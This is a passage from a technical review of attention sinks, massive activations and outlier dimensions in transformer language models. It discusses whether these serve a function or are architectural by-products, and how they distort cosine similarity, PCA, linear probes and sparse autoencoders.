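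The text-length experiment is better controlled, but it doesn't show that sinks are necessary. All the models reached similar losses, which Barbero and colleagues take as a sign that capable models must develop sinks as texts get longer. The same result shows that a model can do well on short texts with almost no sinks. To show that long texts require them, researchers would have to prevent a model from forming sinks while training it on long texts, and find that it performs worse.

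### Large activations and resistance to attack

Fahradyan and colleagues propose a benefit that doesn't involve attention. They found unusually large activations in image classifiers that have no attention blocks, so a need for attention sinks can't explain them.

Their argument starts from networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and computes a simple linear function within each one. A unit with weights w and bias b switches on or off at the boundary where w·x + b = 0. The distance from an input x to that boundary is

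> distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. If one entry of x is enormous and w gives it enough weight, w·x is far from zero and so x is far from the boundary. A small change to x then can't switch the unit. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that a large enough activation can keep an input at any chosen distance from every boundary, provided that no unit's other weights cancel it out.

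They tested three trained transformers by zeroing their four or six most dominant activations. They then made small, deliberately harmful changes to the inputs and counted how many predictions stayed the same. The last column gives the average number of boundaries that pass close to an input:

| Model | Activations | Accuracy | Predictions unchanged by the attack | Nearby boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
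| ViT Tiny | Intact | 71.9% | 39.8% | 48 |
| ViT Tiny | Top four zeroed | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62 |
| Small GPT | Intact | 63.5% | 59.4% | 12 |
| Small GPT | Top four zeroed | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43 |
| Pythia-160M | Intact | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| Pythia-160M | Top six zeroed | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |

Zeroing random activations changed these numbers only slightly. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest activations grew at about the same time in training as the model became more resistant to attack.

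The link to boundaries is plausible. The link to robustness is less certain, because the zeroed models also make many more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and a damaged model might be easier to disturb for other reasons. The timing in Pythia-1.4B is only a correlation.

The proof covers networks without attention or normalization, which limits what it can explain in transformers. With normalization, making an already dominant coordinate ten times larger barely changes the next block's input, so it can't move that input much further from the boundaries.

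The large values in the GPT and Pythia models appear at every token, so these results are more relevant to outlier dimensions than to the spike tokens of LLaMA2.

### Outlier dimensions and common words

A few words make up a large part of any text, so a model with no other information can do better than chance by predicting a common word such as "the". Macocco and colleagues argue that models use outlier dimensions in the last layer to predict common words by default.

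A model calculates a score for each word w in its vocabulary by multiplying the entries of its final vector h by that word's row in the output matrix U. With O for the set of outlier dimensions, the score splits into two parts:

> score(w) = Σ(i in O) hᵢ · U(w, i) + Σ(i not in O) hᵢ · U(w, i)

Pythia-12B has 5,120 coordinates, of which 36 are outlier dimensions. Keeping only those 36 reduced the number of different tokens the model predicted across 50,000 texts from 7,504 to 195, and it predicted "the" 15,272 times. It was right 4.7% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% when keeping 36 random coordinates. Zeroing the 36 outlier dimensions raised the number of different tokens to 11,116 and made the model predict frequent tokens less often, but its accuracy fell from 43.0% to 34.3%.

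Macocco and colleagues found that the outlier dimensions favor "the" almost constantly, even when a rarer word fits better. When Pythia-12B predicts "States", for example, these dimensions still add about 5 to the score of "the", which by itself multiplies its odds by e⁵, or about 148. The model can still predict "States" because the other coordinates add even more to that word's score.

These outlier dimensions act much like a bias, as the massive activations in LLaMA2 do, but they affect the prediction directly rather than through attention. Pythia-12B's parameters fit this interpretation, since 20 of the 39 unusually large biases in its final LayerNorm are on outlier dimensions.

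The pattern holds in five of the eight models. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outlier dimensions contribute almost nothing to the scores of the words they seem to favor, which may explain why removing them hardly affects accuracy. StableLM-12B predicts fewer different tokens, rather than more, without its outlier dimensions. Macocco and colleagues conclude that using outlier dimensions to favor frequent words is common but "by no means necessary".

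Pythia-12B learned to favor common words early in training and only later came to depend on outlier dimensions to do so. After 500 steps, it already predicted words such as "the" and "and" too often, but it had only one outlier dimension, and removing that dimension didn't change its accuracy. Removing the 38 it had at step 4,000 lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, and removing the 21 it had at step 64,000 lowered accuracy by 5.4 points.

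Earlier evidence from BERT also links outlier dimensions to token frequency. Puccetti and colleagues' 2022 study of the three versions of BERT-medium described earlier found that outliers in the hidden layers tend to be larger when the input token is more common, though this relationship weakens in later layers. According to Macocco and colleagues, the 2022 study also found that BERT tends to predict more frequent words after the outliers are removed, which is the opposite of the result for Pythia. The two studies used different kinds of model and different definitions of an outlier, so they don't establish a single function for outlier dimensions.

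### Dependence is not necessity

If removing a component damages a trained model, that shows the model relies on it, but not that every good model must have it. All the weights adapt to one another during training, so later blocks can come to rely on a large constant that is always present, even if the model could have learned to work equally well without it. The same objection applies to the removal test in the 8-bit inference work.

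An experiment by Xiao, Tian and colleagues shows how misleading removal can be. They trained three models with 160 million parameters that differed only in how they handled sinks, then measured perplexity on a long text while keeping different numbers of initial tokens in memory:

| Model | None kept | One kept | Two kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
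| Softmax-1 | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The three models perform equally well when the first four tokens are kept. Discarding all the initial tokens multiplies perplexity by about 1.5 in the ordinary model, 1,600 in the softmax-1 model and 70 in the third. The ordinary model still works fairly well without the first tokens, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the softmax-1 model alone that language modeling is impossible without them.

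Barbero and colleagues found the same with start-of-text markers. They trained one 120-million-parameter model with a marker always in first place and another without it. The two reached almost the same loss, 2.69 and 2.70, so the second model did not need the marker. When they removed the marker from the first model, its sinks disappeared and its loss rose to 7.56, an increase in perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900.

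However, the second model still had sinks, on whichever token came first. The three models that Xiao, Tian and colleagues trained also kept some outlet for their attention. These experiments show that no particular token is necessary, but a defender of the functional view can still argue that models need a sink somewhere, since all of these had one. Only models that train successfully without sinks or massive activations would counter that argument.

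## The case that they are by-products of architecture

Several groups have trained models that predict text about as well as ordinary models despite having almost no massive activations, almost no attention sinks, or very little of either. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that both are side effects of the standard transformer design and usually occur together only because of how its parts interact.

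### Retraining a 7-billion-parameter model

Their evidence comes from a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They then retrained it many times, changing one part of the recipe each time. These are some of the results, with the sink ratio again counting heads that give the first token more than 30% of their attention:

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
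|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-norm, head dimension 128) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalization, query-key variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Head dimension 64 | 10.3 | 37.7% | 2,112 |
| Head dimension 32 | 10.5 | 27.9% | 829 |
| Head dimension 16 | 10.8 | 9.8% | 315 |
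| Head dimension 8 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

Sandwich normalization adds a second RMSNorm at the end of each block:

> h_new = h + RMSNorm(F(RMSNorm(h)))

Normalization limits each of the 4,096 entries to a magnitude of 64 before the gain, so a block would need a gain of about 40 on one coordinate to write LLaMA2-7B's average massive activation of 2,557 in a single step.

The query-key variant normalizes the input to the queries and keys only. Because the largest activation then falls to 92, Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer that models produce massive activations mainly to influence queries and keys. But the values in this variant are computed from the unnormalized residual stream, so a coordinate in the thousands would reach them at full size. That alone could steer training away from such coordinates and explain the drop.

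DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a function that treats each coordinate separately:

> DynamicTanh(h)ᵢ = gᵢ · tanh(α · hᵢ) + bᵢ

The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and the model learns α, g and b. In the earlier example of a spike token, RMSNorm shrank the ordinary entries from 0.5 to 0.011. With DynamicTanh and an α of 0.5, an entry of 0.5 gives a tanh of 0.24 whether or not another entry is 2,600. Because a huge value no longer shrinks the other entries, a massive activation can't produce a fixed key in the usual way. The model still has more heads with sinks than the standard one. Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute this to "alternative strategies" for marking the first token but don't identify them.

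These results are good evidence that sinks don't need massive activations of the usual size. But "suppressed" is a better word than "eliminated", because 520 and 153 are still above the absolute cut-off of 100. The study gives only one result per setting, so a perplexity difference of 0.1 could be chance, but the 7- to 41-fold reductions in the largest activation are much less likely to be.

Massive activations also appear without the feed-forward amplifier, though they are smaller. Replacing the feed-forward blocks with extra attention blocks, which build up large values gradually, produced a maximum activation of 637 and raised the sink ratio to 73.9%.

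### Head size and text length

Smaller heads nearly eliminate the sinks, but perplexity rises from 10.1 to 11.3. Part of that rise comes from the loss of total attention capacity. A model with 512 heads of dimension 8 has the same total capacity as the standard model with 32 heads of dimension 128. Its perplexity is 10.7 and its sink ratio is 11.0%, so the size of each head matters even when total capacity is held constant.

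Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain this geometrically, arguing that a larger head has more room to keep the sink's key apart from the other keys. The softmax arithmetic also suggests that a larger head can form a stronger sink. If a query and the sink's key point in the same direction, with every entry of size 1, their score is d_head / √d_head = √d_head, which is 2.8 for a head of dimension 8 and 11.3 for one of dimension 128. If 1,000 other tokens have scores of zero, the sink gets about 2% of the attention in the small head and 99% in the large one. This is only a rough guide, because training can give the small head larger entries to compensate.

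The researchers also varied which positions in a text counted towards the training loss:

| Positions that counted | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
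| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

When the early positions didn't count, most of the sinks disappeared, but the largest activation became up to 11 times as large. Massive activations can therefore occur without many sinks. Sinks can also occur without them.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with predictions from short contexts. In their view, a head that specializes in nearby words uses the first token to avoid mixing in distant ones, and a model needs this less if it only predicts from long contexts. This fits poorly with the account of Barbero and colleagues, who found almost no sinks after training on 128-token sequences and many more after training on longer ones. In the 7B models, the sink ratio hardly changed as the maximum training length grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens. The studies used different model sizes and lengths, so the increase that Barbero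 and colleagues found may happen below 256 tokens.

A model that never learns to predict the first thousand tokens of a text also can't replace an ordinary one. These runs show that a model can predict from long contexts with few sinks, but not that a general-purpose model can work without them.

### Gated attention

The best-tested way to remove both phenomena is to give each head a gate. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants at Alibaba's Qwen team. The most effective one multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1:

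> gated output(t) = output(t) ⊙ σ(W_g · x(t))

Here x(t) is the attending token's normalized vector, W_g is a learned matrix, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). If the gate is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream, whichever tokens it attends to.

The researchers tested the variants in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.54 billion are active for any one token. They trained each version on 400 billion tokens. MMLU is a test of general knowledge, and the last column averages each layer's largest activation over all layers, so it isn't comparable with the peaks in the 7B study:

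| Gate | Perplexity | MMLU | Attention to first token | Largest activation, layer average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 58.79 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Head output, one gate per entry | 5.761 | 60.82 | 4.8% | 94 |
| Head output, one gate per head | 5.792 | 60.05 | 7.3% | 98 |
| Head output, gates shared across heads | 5.801 | 60.06 | 30.1% | 286 |
| Values | 5.820 | 59.17 | 29.7% | 125 |
| Head output, same gate for every input | 5.917 | 59.02 | 36.4% | 471 |
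| Head output, gate never below 0.5 | 5.900 | 60.05 | 45.1% | 892 |

Extra parameters don't explain the improvement. A separate gate for each entry adds 201 million parameters, but adding the same number through more query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. Using one gate per head adds only 1.6 million parameters.

The gate in the last row can't go below 0.5, so it can't switch a head off, and it leaves the sinks and massive activations nearly intact. It still gives almost half of the full gate's improvement in perplexity, so a good part of the benefit must come from something other than removing outliers. Qiu and colleagues attribute this part to the nonlinear step that the gate inserts between two matrices that would otherwise act as one.

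Gating the values cuts the massive activations by 88% and lowers the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 29.7%. Qiu and colleagues write that this gate does not reduce attention to the first token, which is inconsistent with their own figures. Their conclusion that attention sinks don't depend on massive activations still holds, because the remaining sink is large.

The gains also hold in longer training. In dense models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, gating lowered perplexity from 6.180 to 6.130 and raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 69.07 to 70.20. The gated model had narrower feed-forward blocks to keep the parameter counts equal. In another comparison, training at a high learning rate diverged without gates but not with them.

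Removing the sinks didn't harm performance on long texts either. On the RULER test at 32,000 tokens, the gated model scored 79.77 and the ungated model 79.50. After Qiu and colleagues extended both models to 128,000 tokens by adjusting how they encode position, the gated model scored 58.82 and the ungated model 31.65. They suggest that ordinary sinks adapt poorly to the adjustment, but have no rigorous explanation.

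Two outside groups have confirmed the main effect. Sun, Canziani and colleagues added gates to their 7B model:

| What the gate depends on | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current vector, one gate per entry | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Current vector, one gate per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Current vector, one gate for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Nothing, one fixed gate per entry | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
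| Position in the text | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| The token's starting vector | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Most of the attention sinks disappear only when each head has its own gate that depends on the current vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues therefore see a sink as a makeshift gate that can turn a head off, depending on the text.

The other confirmation comes from Kim, Shin and Park (2026) at KAIST. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, they trained the Pythia-410M architecture with and without gates. Gating reduced attention to the first token from 8.4% to 1.3% and the largest activation from 320 to 67.4. They also analysed a gated Qwen model with about 1 billion parameters and found that the gate weakens the patterns that line up with attention to sink tokens more than it weakens others.

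### Released models with gates or learned sinks

At least two families of released models have such mechanisms. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from September 2025, uses the gate, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models include the learned number described earlier in each head's softmax.

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) compares the activations of several released models on the same texts. Qwen3-Next has weaker attention sinks than the others, and gpt-oss has no sinks on real tokens and no massive activations. The paper is independent of OpenAI but not of Qwen3-Next's developers, because it shares several authors with the original work on gated attention. Kim and colleagues had no such connection, but they tested smaller gated models.

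Even gpt-oss has what *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* calls "residual sinks", coordinates that stay large across inputs and appear as vertical stripes in activation plots. They resemble outlier dimensions, so the learned number seems to remove the spike tokens but not this other kind of outlier. Kaul and colleagues found something similar with softmax-1, which lowered kurtosis mainly at the first token. But gpt-oss differs from the other released models in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

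### Clamping the massive coordinates

The retraining experiments show what a model can learn to do without. A different question is whether the massive activations cause the sinks in a model that already has both. In July 2026, Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, tested this by clamping the three most massive coordinates to zero or to the layer's median throughout the network:

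| Model | Attention to first token, intact | Attention to first token, clamped | Loss, intact | Loss, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 54.7% | 55.0% | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 64.0% | 71.3% | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.5% | 4.9% | 3.2 | 14.1 |

Clamping three random coordinates instead raised the loss by at most 0.18. In Llama-3-8B, the sink nearly vanished, and the attention it had received spread over many tokens. Attention from each token to itself and to the previous token barely changed. The sink survived in the other two models.

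Li concludes that the causal direction depends on architecture. Llama uses RMSNorm, encodes position by rotating whole queries and keys, and sends the signal for the sink through a few coordinates. GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm and produce their sinks in some other way. The data fit this explanation, but the test compared one RMSNorm model with two much smaller LayerNorm models, so it can't separate the effect of architecture from that of size. Llama-3-8B is about 20 times the size of Pythia-410M and was also trained differently. The test used only eight text sequences.

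Li clamped coordinates 130, 357 and 966 in Pythia-410M, the same three that McClendon and colleagues identified. McClendon's group found that zeroing all three at an earlier checkpoint lowered attention to the first token by 0.08, while Li found that clamping them in the finished model raised it by about 0.07. The mechanism behind the attention sink may change during training, although the two tests also differed in other ways.

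The loss more than doubled in GPT-2 and Pythia even though their sinks survived, so losing the sink can't explain the damage there. Li clamped the coordinates at every token, not only the spike tokens. Kaul and colleagues found that the outlier coordinates in GPT2-Medium are large at all positions. If the same is true of GPT-2 small, clamping them also removes outlier dimensions that the model relies on.

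### Massive activations as brakes on gradients

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, argue that the causation runs the other way during training, from sinks to massive activations. A token's value vector v(j) receives a gradient from itself and every later token that attends to it:

> gradient of v(j) = Σ(t ≥ j) a(t, j) · gradient of output(t)

Suppose 1,000 later tokens each give half their attention to the first token. If their gradients all have the same size and direction, the first token's value receives 500 times the gradient of a single output. If the directions are unrelated, it receives about 16 times (0.5 × √1,000). In models such as Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens.

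RMSNorm can weaken this gradient on its way back to earlier layers. Making a token's vector ten times longer barely changes the normalized vector, but it divides the gradient passing back through the normalization by about ten. Chen and colleagues propose that massive activations grow because they reduce the excess gradient in this way.

If so, another brake should make them unnecessary. The researchers designed V-scale, which shortens each value vector according to its own length:

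> new v = v · ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)

C is positive and learned separately for each head. Sink tokens usually have short value vectors, so V-scale affects them most. If ‖v‖² is C/9, V-scale shrinks the vector to a tenth of its original length. It also reduces the gradient to a tenth in directions perpendicular to v and to 28% along v. V-scale doesn't directly alter the attention weights in that layer, because they depend only on queries and keys.

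Chen and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 0.3 and 1 billion parameters. In the smaller model, V-scale reduced the gradient at the first token from about 40 times the early-token average to 5.6 times. The first token's residual-stream vector became much shorter in both models, but the attention sinks remained and strengthened slightly in several layers.

V-scale also changes the values the model uses to make predictions, which could have shrunk the activations directly. To test this, the researchers trained another 0.3B model that used the ordinary values for its predictions and applied V-scale only to the gradients. Its massive activations shrank by a similar amount, while substantial sinks remained. This result considerably strengthens the case that V-scale shrinks the activations through the gradients.

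The 1B model with V-scale performed about as well as the ordinary one. It scored slightly lower on two tests of common-sense reasoning, HellaSwag (51.29 versus 51.59) and WinoGrande (53.28 versus 54.22), and higher on some other tests. It was more accurate at retrieving one of several facts hidden in a text of 8,192 tokens (62.0% versus 48.3%), but results on some harder retrieval tests were mixed.

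McClendon and colleagues support part of this account. In their 51M model, they zeroed large coordinates one at a time and multiplied the resulting gradient by the vector's root-mean-square size. The product stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, as expected if the size of the whole vector controls the gradient. But zeroing the largest coordinate changed that size by only about 5%. The need to limit the gradient can explain why the sink token's vector is long, but not why its length is concentrated in one or two coordinates.

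The text-length experiment is harder to reconcile with this explanation. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues left the early positions out of the loss, the sinks mostly disappeared, but the largest activation grew by a factor of about 2 to 11 in every run. If massive activations were only a response to gradients from sinks, they should have shrunk, so something else must also be able to drive their growth.

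The V-scale and clamping results are compatible. The clamping test shows that the trained Llama-3-8B uses massive activations to maintain its sinks. V-scale shows that smaller Llama-style models can learn to maintain sinks another way when training no longer rewards massive activations.

### Whether the replacements do the same job

Supporters of the functional view can accept nearly all these results. A gate lets a head contribute nothing, which is what they say a sink is for. The explicit biases that Sun, Chen and colleagues added to GPT-2 likewise did the job of the implicit biases that massive activations had supplied. On this reading, the model does need these functions, but massive activations are only one way to provide them.

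*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* makes this argument by describing how a model can use outliers to scale down other values. One large score in a softmax shrinks the weights on all other tokens, and one large coordinate before RMSNorm shrinks all the other coordinates. The paper presents Qwen3-Next's gate as another way to rescale values, which leaves the model less dependent on outliers.

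The gate comparisons support the functional view of sinks. A gate that responds to the current vector removes them, while a fixed gate leaves them almost untouched, which is hard to explain if sinks are merely an accident of the softmax. Sink ratios also tend to be lower in the 7B models with poorly chosen training settings. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call the ratio a proxy for "optimization health", but it isn't a reliable one, since keeping the learning rate constant raised the ratio to 56.8% while perplexity worsened from 10.1 to 10.7.

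The by-product view is much stronger for massive activations. Sandwich normalization, DynamicTanh and V-scale all suppress them without adding a gate, and the models perform about as well as before. These models may still need some way to mark the first token or control its gradient, but they don't need a value in the thousands for that.

The evidence on sinks is less complete. In the 7B experiments, the models that lost most of their sinks either had gates, never trained on short contexts, or predicted text worse because of smaller heads or poorly chosen optimizer settings. These experiments therefore don't show that an ordinary model can do without both sinks and a substitute for them. A direct test would penalize attention to sink tokens throughout training, without a gate or other substitute, and compare the resulting model with a standard one on short and long texts.

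## Effects on methods that read activations: similarity, variance, probes and sparse autoencoders

Most released models have outliers, whether or not they need them, so outliers affect the methods researchers use to read a model's internal vectors. To see which methods they distort and why, it helps to check whether rotating every vector in the same way would change a method's result.

Outliers distort many standard methods because of their size, not because they align with an axis. The distortion would be just as large if a rotation spread each outlier evenly over thousands of coordinates. Cosine similarity depends only on lengths and inner products, which rotations preserve. Rotations also preserve the squared error between a vector and its reconstruction. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the data's variance lies along each one. Rotating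 the data turns these directions, but each keeps its share of the variance.

Alignment does matter for methods that treat coordinates one at a time, such as studying what a single coordinate responds to, counting values above a threshold (as the 2022 rule does) and measuring kurtosis. These methods would detect little unusual in a suitably rotated copy of the model, even though the copy makes the same predictions.

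### Cosine similarity

Take two vectors with 4,096 coordinates that both have the value 60 on the same coordinate. All their other entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The shared coordinate adds 60² = 3,600 to the inner product, and the others add roughly zero. Each vector's squared length is about 3,600 + 4,095 = 7,695, so

> cosine similarity ≈ 3,600 / 7,695 ≈ 0.47

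Without the shared value, the similarity would be close to zero. A Hadamard rotation would reduce the outlier's contribution to 0.94 per coordinate (60 / 64), which is too small to stand out, but the similarity would still be 0.47.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured this effect in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and another language model called XLNet, all with 768 coordinates. They split the cosine similarity of two vectors u and v into one term per coordinate:

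> contribution of coordinate i = uᵢ · vᵢ / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

They then averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They also removed the coordinates with the largest contributions and checked how much of the variance in the original similarities the remaining coordinates could explain. These are results for one late layer of each model:

| Model | Layer | Average similarity | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three | Variance explained without top coordinate | Variance explained without top three |
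|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT | 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 12% | 15% |

The last two columns matter most. In these layers, one to three coordinates as well as raising similarity overall, determine most of the differences in similarity between pairs. A large but constant coordinate would also raise every similarity, but the differences between pairs would still reflect the other coordinates. In BERT, removing a single coordinate almost completely changes which pairs of tokens look similar.

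These coordinates respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first-position tokens have an average similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. Two tokens may therefore be highly similar only because each came first in its text.

### Repairing similarity measures

Timkey and van Schijndel tested four repairs by comparing the models' similarity scores for word pairs with human ratings. Standardization, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, gave the most consistent improvement. It helped in every layer except the early layers of BERT.

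Subtracting only the mean did not help in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier coordinates also vary a lot between tokens. The "all-but-the-top" method subtracts the mean and also removes the leading principal components. Removing seven components generally worked, but results were poor in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Comparing the ranks of the entries instead of their values helped in every layer, though often less than standardization did.

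After standardization, the late layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better. Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few coordinates had obscured the late layers' information about word meaning, which earlier researchers had concluded was lost.

Standardization, unlike cosine similarity, depends on the choice of axes. It can shrink an outlier because the outlier is confined to one coordinate. If a rotation spread the outlier over all the coordinates, standardization would still remove its mean, but it would scale every coordinate by a similar amount and leave most of the outlier's variation in place. Outliers are therefore easier to repair when they align with an axis, although all-but-the-top works equally well in any basis.

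When a coordinate has a massive activation, standardizing it can almost erase what it represents at ordinary tokens. Suppose a coordinate is 2,600 at the first of 2,048 tokens and around 0.5 in magnitude at the others. The first value raises the standard deviation to about 57. Dividing by 57 shrinks a difference of 0.5 between two ordinary tokens to less than 0.01. Analysts can avoid this by leaving out spike tokens when they calculate the mean and standard deviation.

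A coordinate's influence on similarity also doesn't reliably predict its influence on the model's output. When Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed single coordinates in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the ones that dominated similarity barely affected the predictions. This doesn't conflict with the removal tests that did more damage, because those zeroed several coordinates at once or zeroed coordinates in every layer.

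### Why middle layers look low-dimensional

Token vectors in the middle layers of many models seem to occupy very few directions, a pattern known as a compression valley. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* traces it to massive activations. The usual measure starts from a matrix X with one row per token. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest, describe how strongly the rows extend along a set of perpendicular directions. The entropy of their squares measures how evenly the rows use those directions:

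> pⱼ = σⱼ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)
>
> entropy = −Σⱼ pⱼ · log pⱼ

The entropy is close to zero if one direction dominates. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α be the average squared cosine between the first vector and the others, weighted by their squared lengths. The paper proves that

> σ₁² ≥ M + α · R

This follows because σ₁² is the largest sum of the rows' squared components along any single direction. Along the first token's direction, the first row contributes M and the others contribute α · R. A large enough M therefore lowers the entropy, regardless of the other tokens.

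For example, suppose the first token has coordinates of 2,600 and −1,500, and the other 2,047 tokens have a root-mean-square value of 0.5 across 4,096 coordinates. Then M is about 9.01 million and R is 2,047 × 4,096 × 0.25, or about 2.10 million. Even if every other vector is perpendicular to the first, one direction accounts for at least 81% of the total.

In six models, entropy fell in the layers where the first token's vector became extremely long. When what the first feed-forward block adds to that token was removed in LLaMA3 8B, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. This is good evidence that the massive activation causes the drop in entropy, known as the compression valley, in this model.

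However, a single row can cause all of this, so low entropy doesn't mean that the other tokens' vectors have lost any dimensions. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the first principal component (PC1) held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, dropping the first position reduced this share from 97% to 3%, so nearly all of the apparent compression there came from that one position.

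In Qwen-2.5-7B, however, PC1 still accounted for 99.7% of the variance without the first position. Other spike tokens could explain this. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes sinks that appear away from the start of the text, differ from the usual ones, and occur only in certain models. Dropping the first token therefore doesn't reliably fix the problem in every model.

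The size of the effect also depends on the length of the text. In the example above, cutting the text to 128 tokens would raise the first token's share from 81% to 98.6%, because there would be fewer ordinary tokens. Delisle and Tan cut their training texts at 128 tokens, so models with massive activations mainly at the first token would probably show less dominance in longer texts.

### Linear probes

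A linear probe predicts a property of a text from a weighted sum of a vector's entries, w·h + b. It is less vulnerable to outliers than cosine similarity, because training can give the outlier coordinates little weight and let b absorb any constant. But many analysts penalize the length of w to prevent overfitting, and this favors large coordinates because even a small weight on them can change the result.

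If the token vectors are averaged before probing, a probe could also use text length as a shortcut. When the first token has a value of 2,600 on one coordinate and the other tokens average near zero there, the mean is about 20 for a text of 128 tokens and 1.3 for one of 2,048, so the averaged coordinate mostly reflects the text's length.

There is little direct evidence on how often this matters. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, linear probes performed best between 25% and 75% of the way through the network, where the massive activations are strongest. The paper suggests that compression helps with such tasks. But the match in depth is only a correlation, and the compression can come entirely from the first token, so it doesn't necessarily affect the information in the other tokens. The result does show that useful information remains easy to read in layers with very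 low entropy.

Some researchers use activations from a layer before the outliers appear. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) takes its vectors from layer 10 of Evo, a model of genome sequences, because the massive activations and the compression begin at layer 11.

### How one token can dominate an autoencoder's score

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a vector x from a large dictionary of learned directions d₁ to d_m, of which only a few have non-zero strengths z for any one token:

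> x̂ = b + z₁ · d₁ + z₂ · d₂ + … + z_m · d_m

Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to a feature people can understand. Training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² while keeping few directions active. The common TopK version keeps only the k largest strengths.

Squared error gives long vectors most of the weight. In the example of 2,048 tokens, the first token has about 81% of the total squared length. An autoencoder that rebuilt only this token and returned zero for the other 2,047 would still account for 81% of the total. If it also rebuilt two-thirds of the squared length of each of the other tokens, it would account for 94%, despite missing a third of the squared length of nearly every vector it is used to analyze.

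Delisle and Tan express this for any set of vectors. Let w be PC1's share of the variance. Then

> total error = w · (error along PC1) + (1 − w) · (error outside PC1)

Sparse autoencoders reconstruct the first principal component (PC1) almost perfectly, so nearly all their error lies outside it. If PC1 accounts for a fraction w of the total variance, the fraction of variance they miss outside PC1 is about 1 / (1 − w) times the fraction they miss overall. The autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1, about 890 times the fraction they missed overall.

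### Dictionary entries spent on outliers

Outliers also affect which directions an autoencoder learns. Delisle and Tan found that TopK autoencoders usually rebuild massive activations by combining many dictionary entries that each point partly along PC1, although the activations lie roughly along one direction and a single entry would be enough. They call these entries tiles. Each dictionary had 38 to 106 of them, or about 1% of the entries in use.

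A small example shows how tiles work. Let v be the direction of PC1 and u a direction perpendicular to it. Two entries can each lie at 60 degrees to v:

> d₁ = 0.5 · v + 0.87 · u
>
> d₂ = 0.5 · v − 0.87 · u

To rebuild a component of size 1,000 along v, both entries need a strength of 1,000, and their parts along u cancel. The error is zero, as it would be with one entry along v, so TopK doesn't favor either solution as long as it has enough active entries. Different random seeds therefore lead to different tiles.

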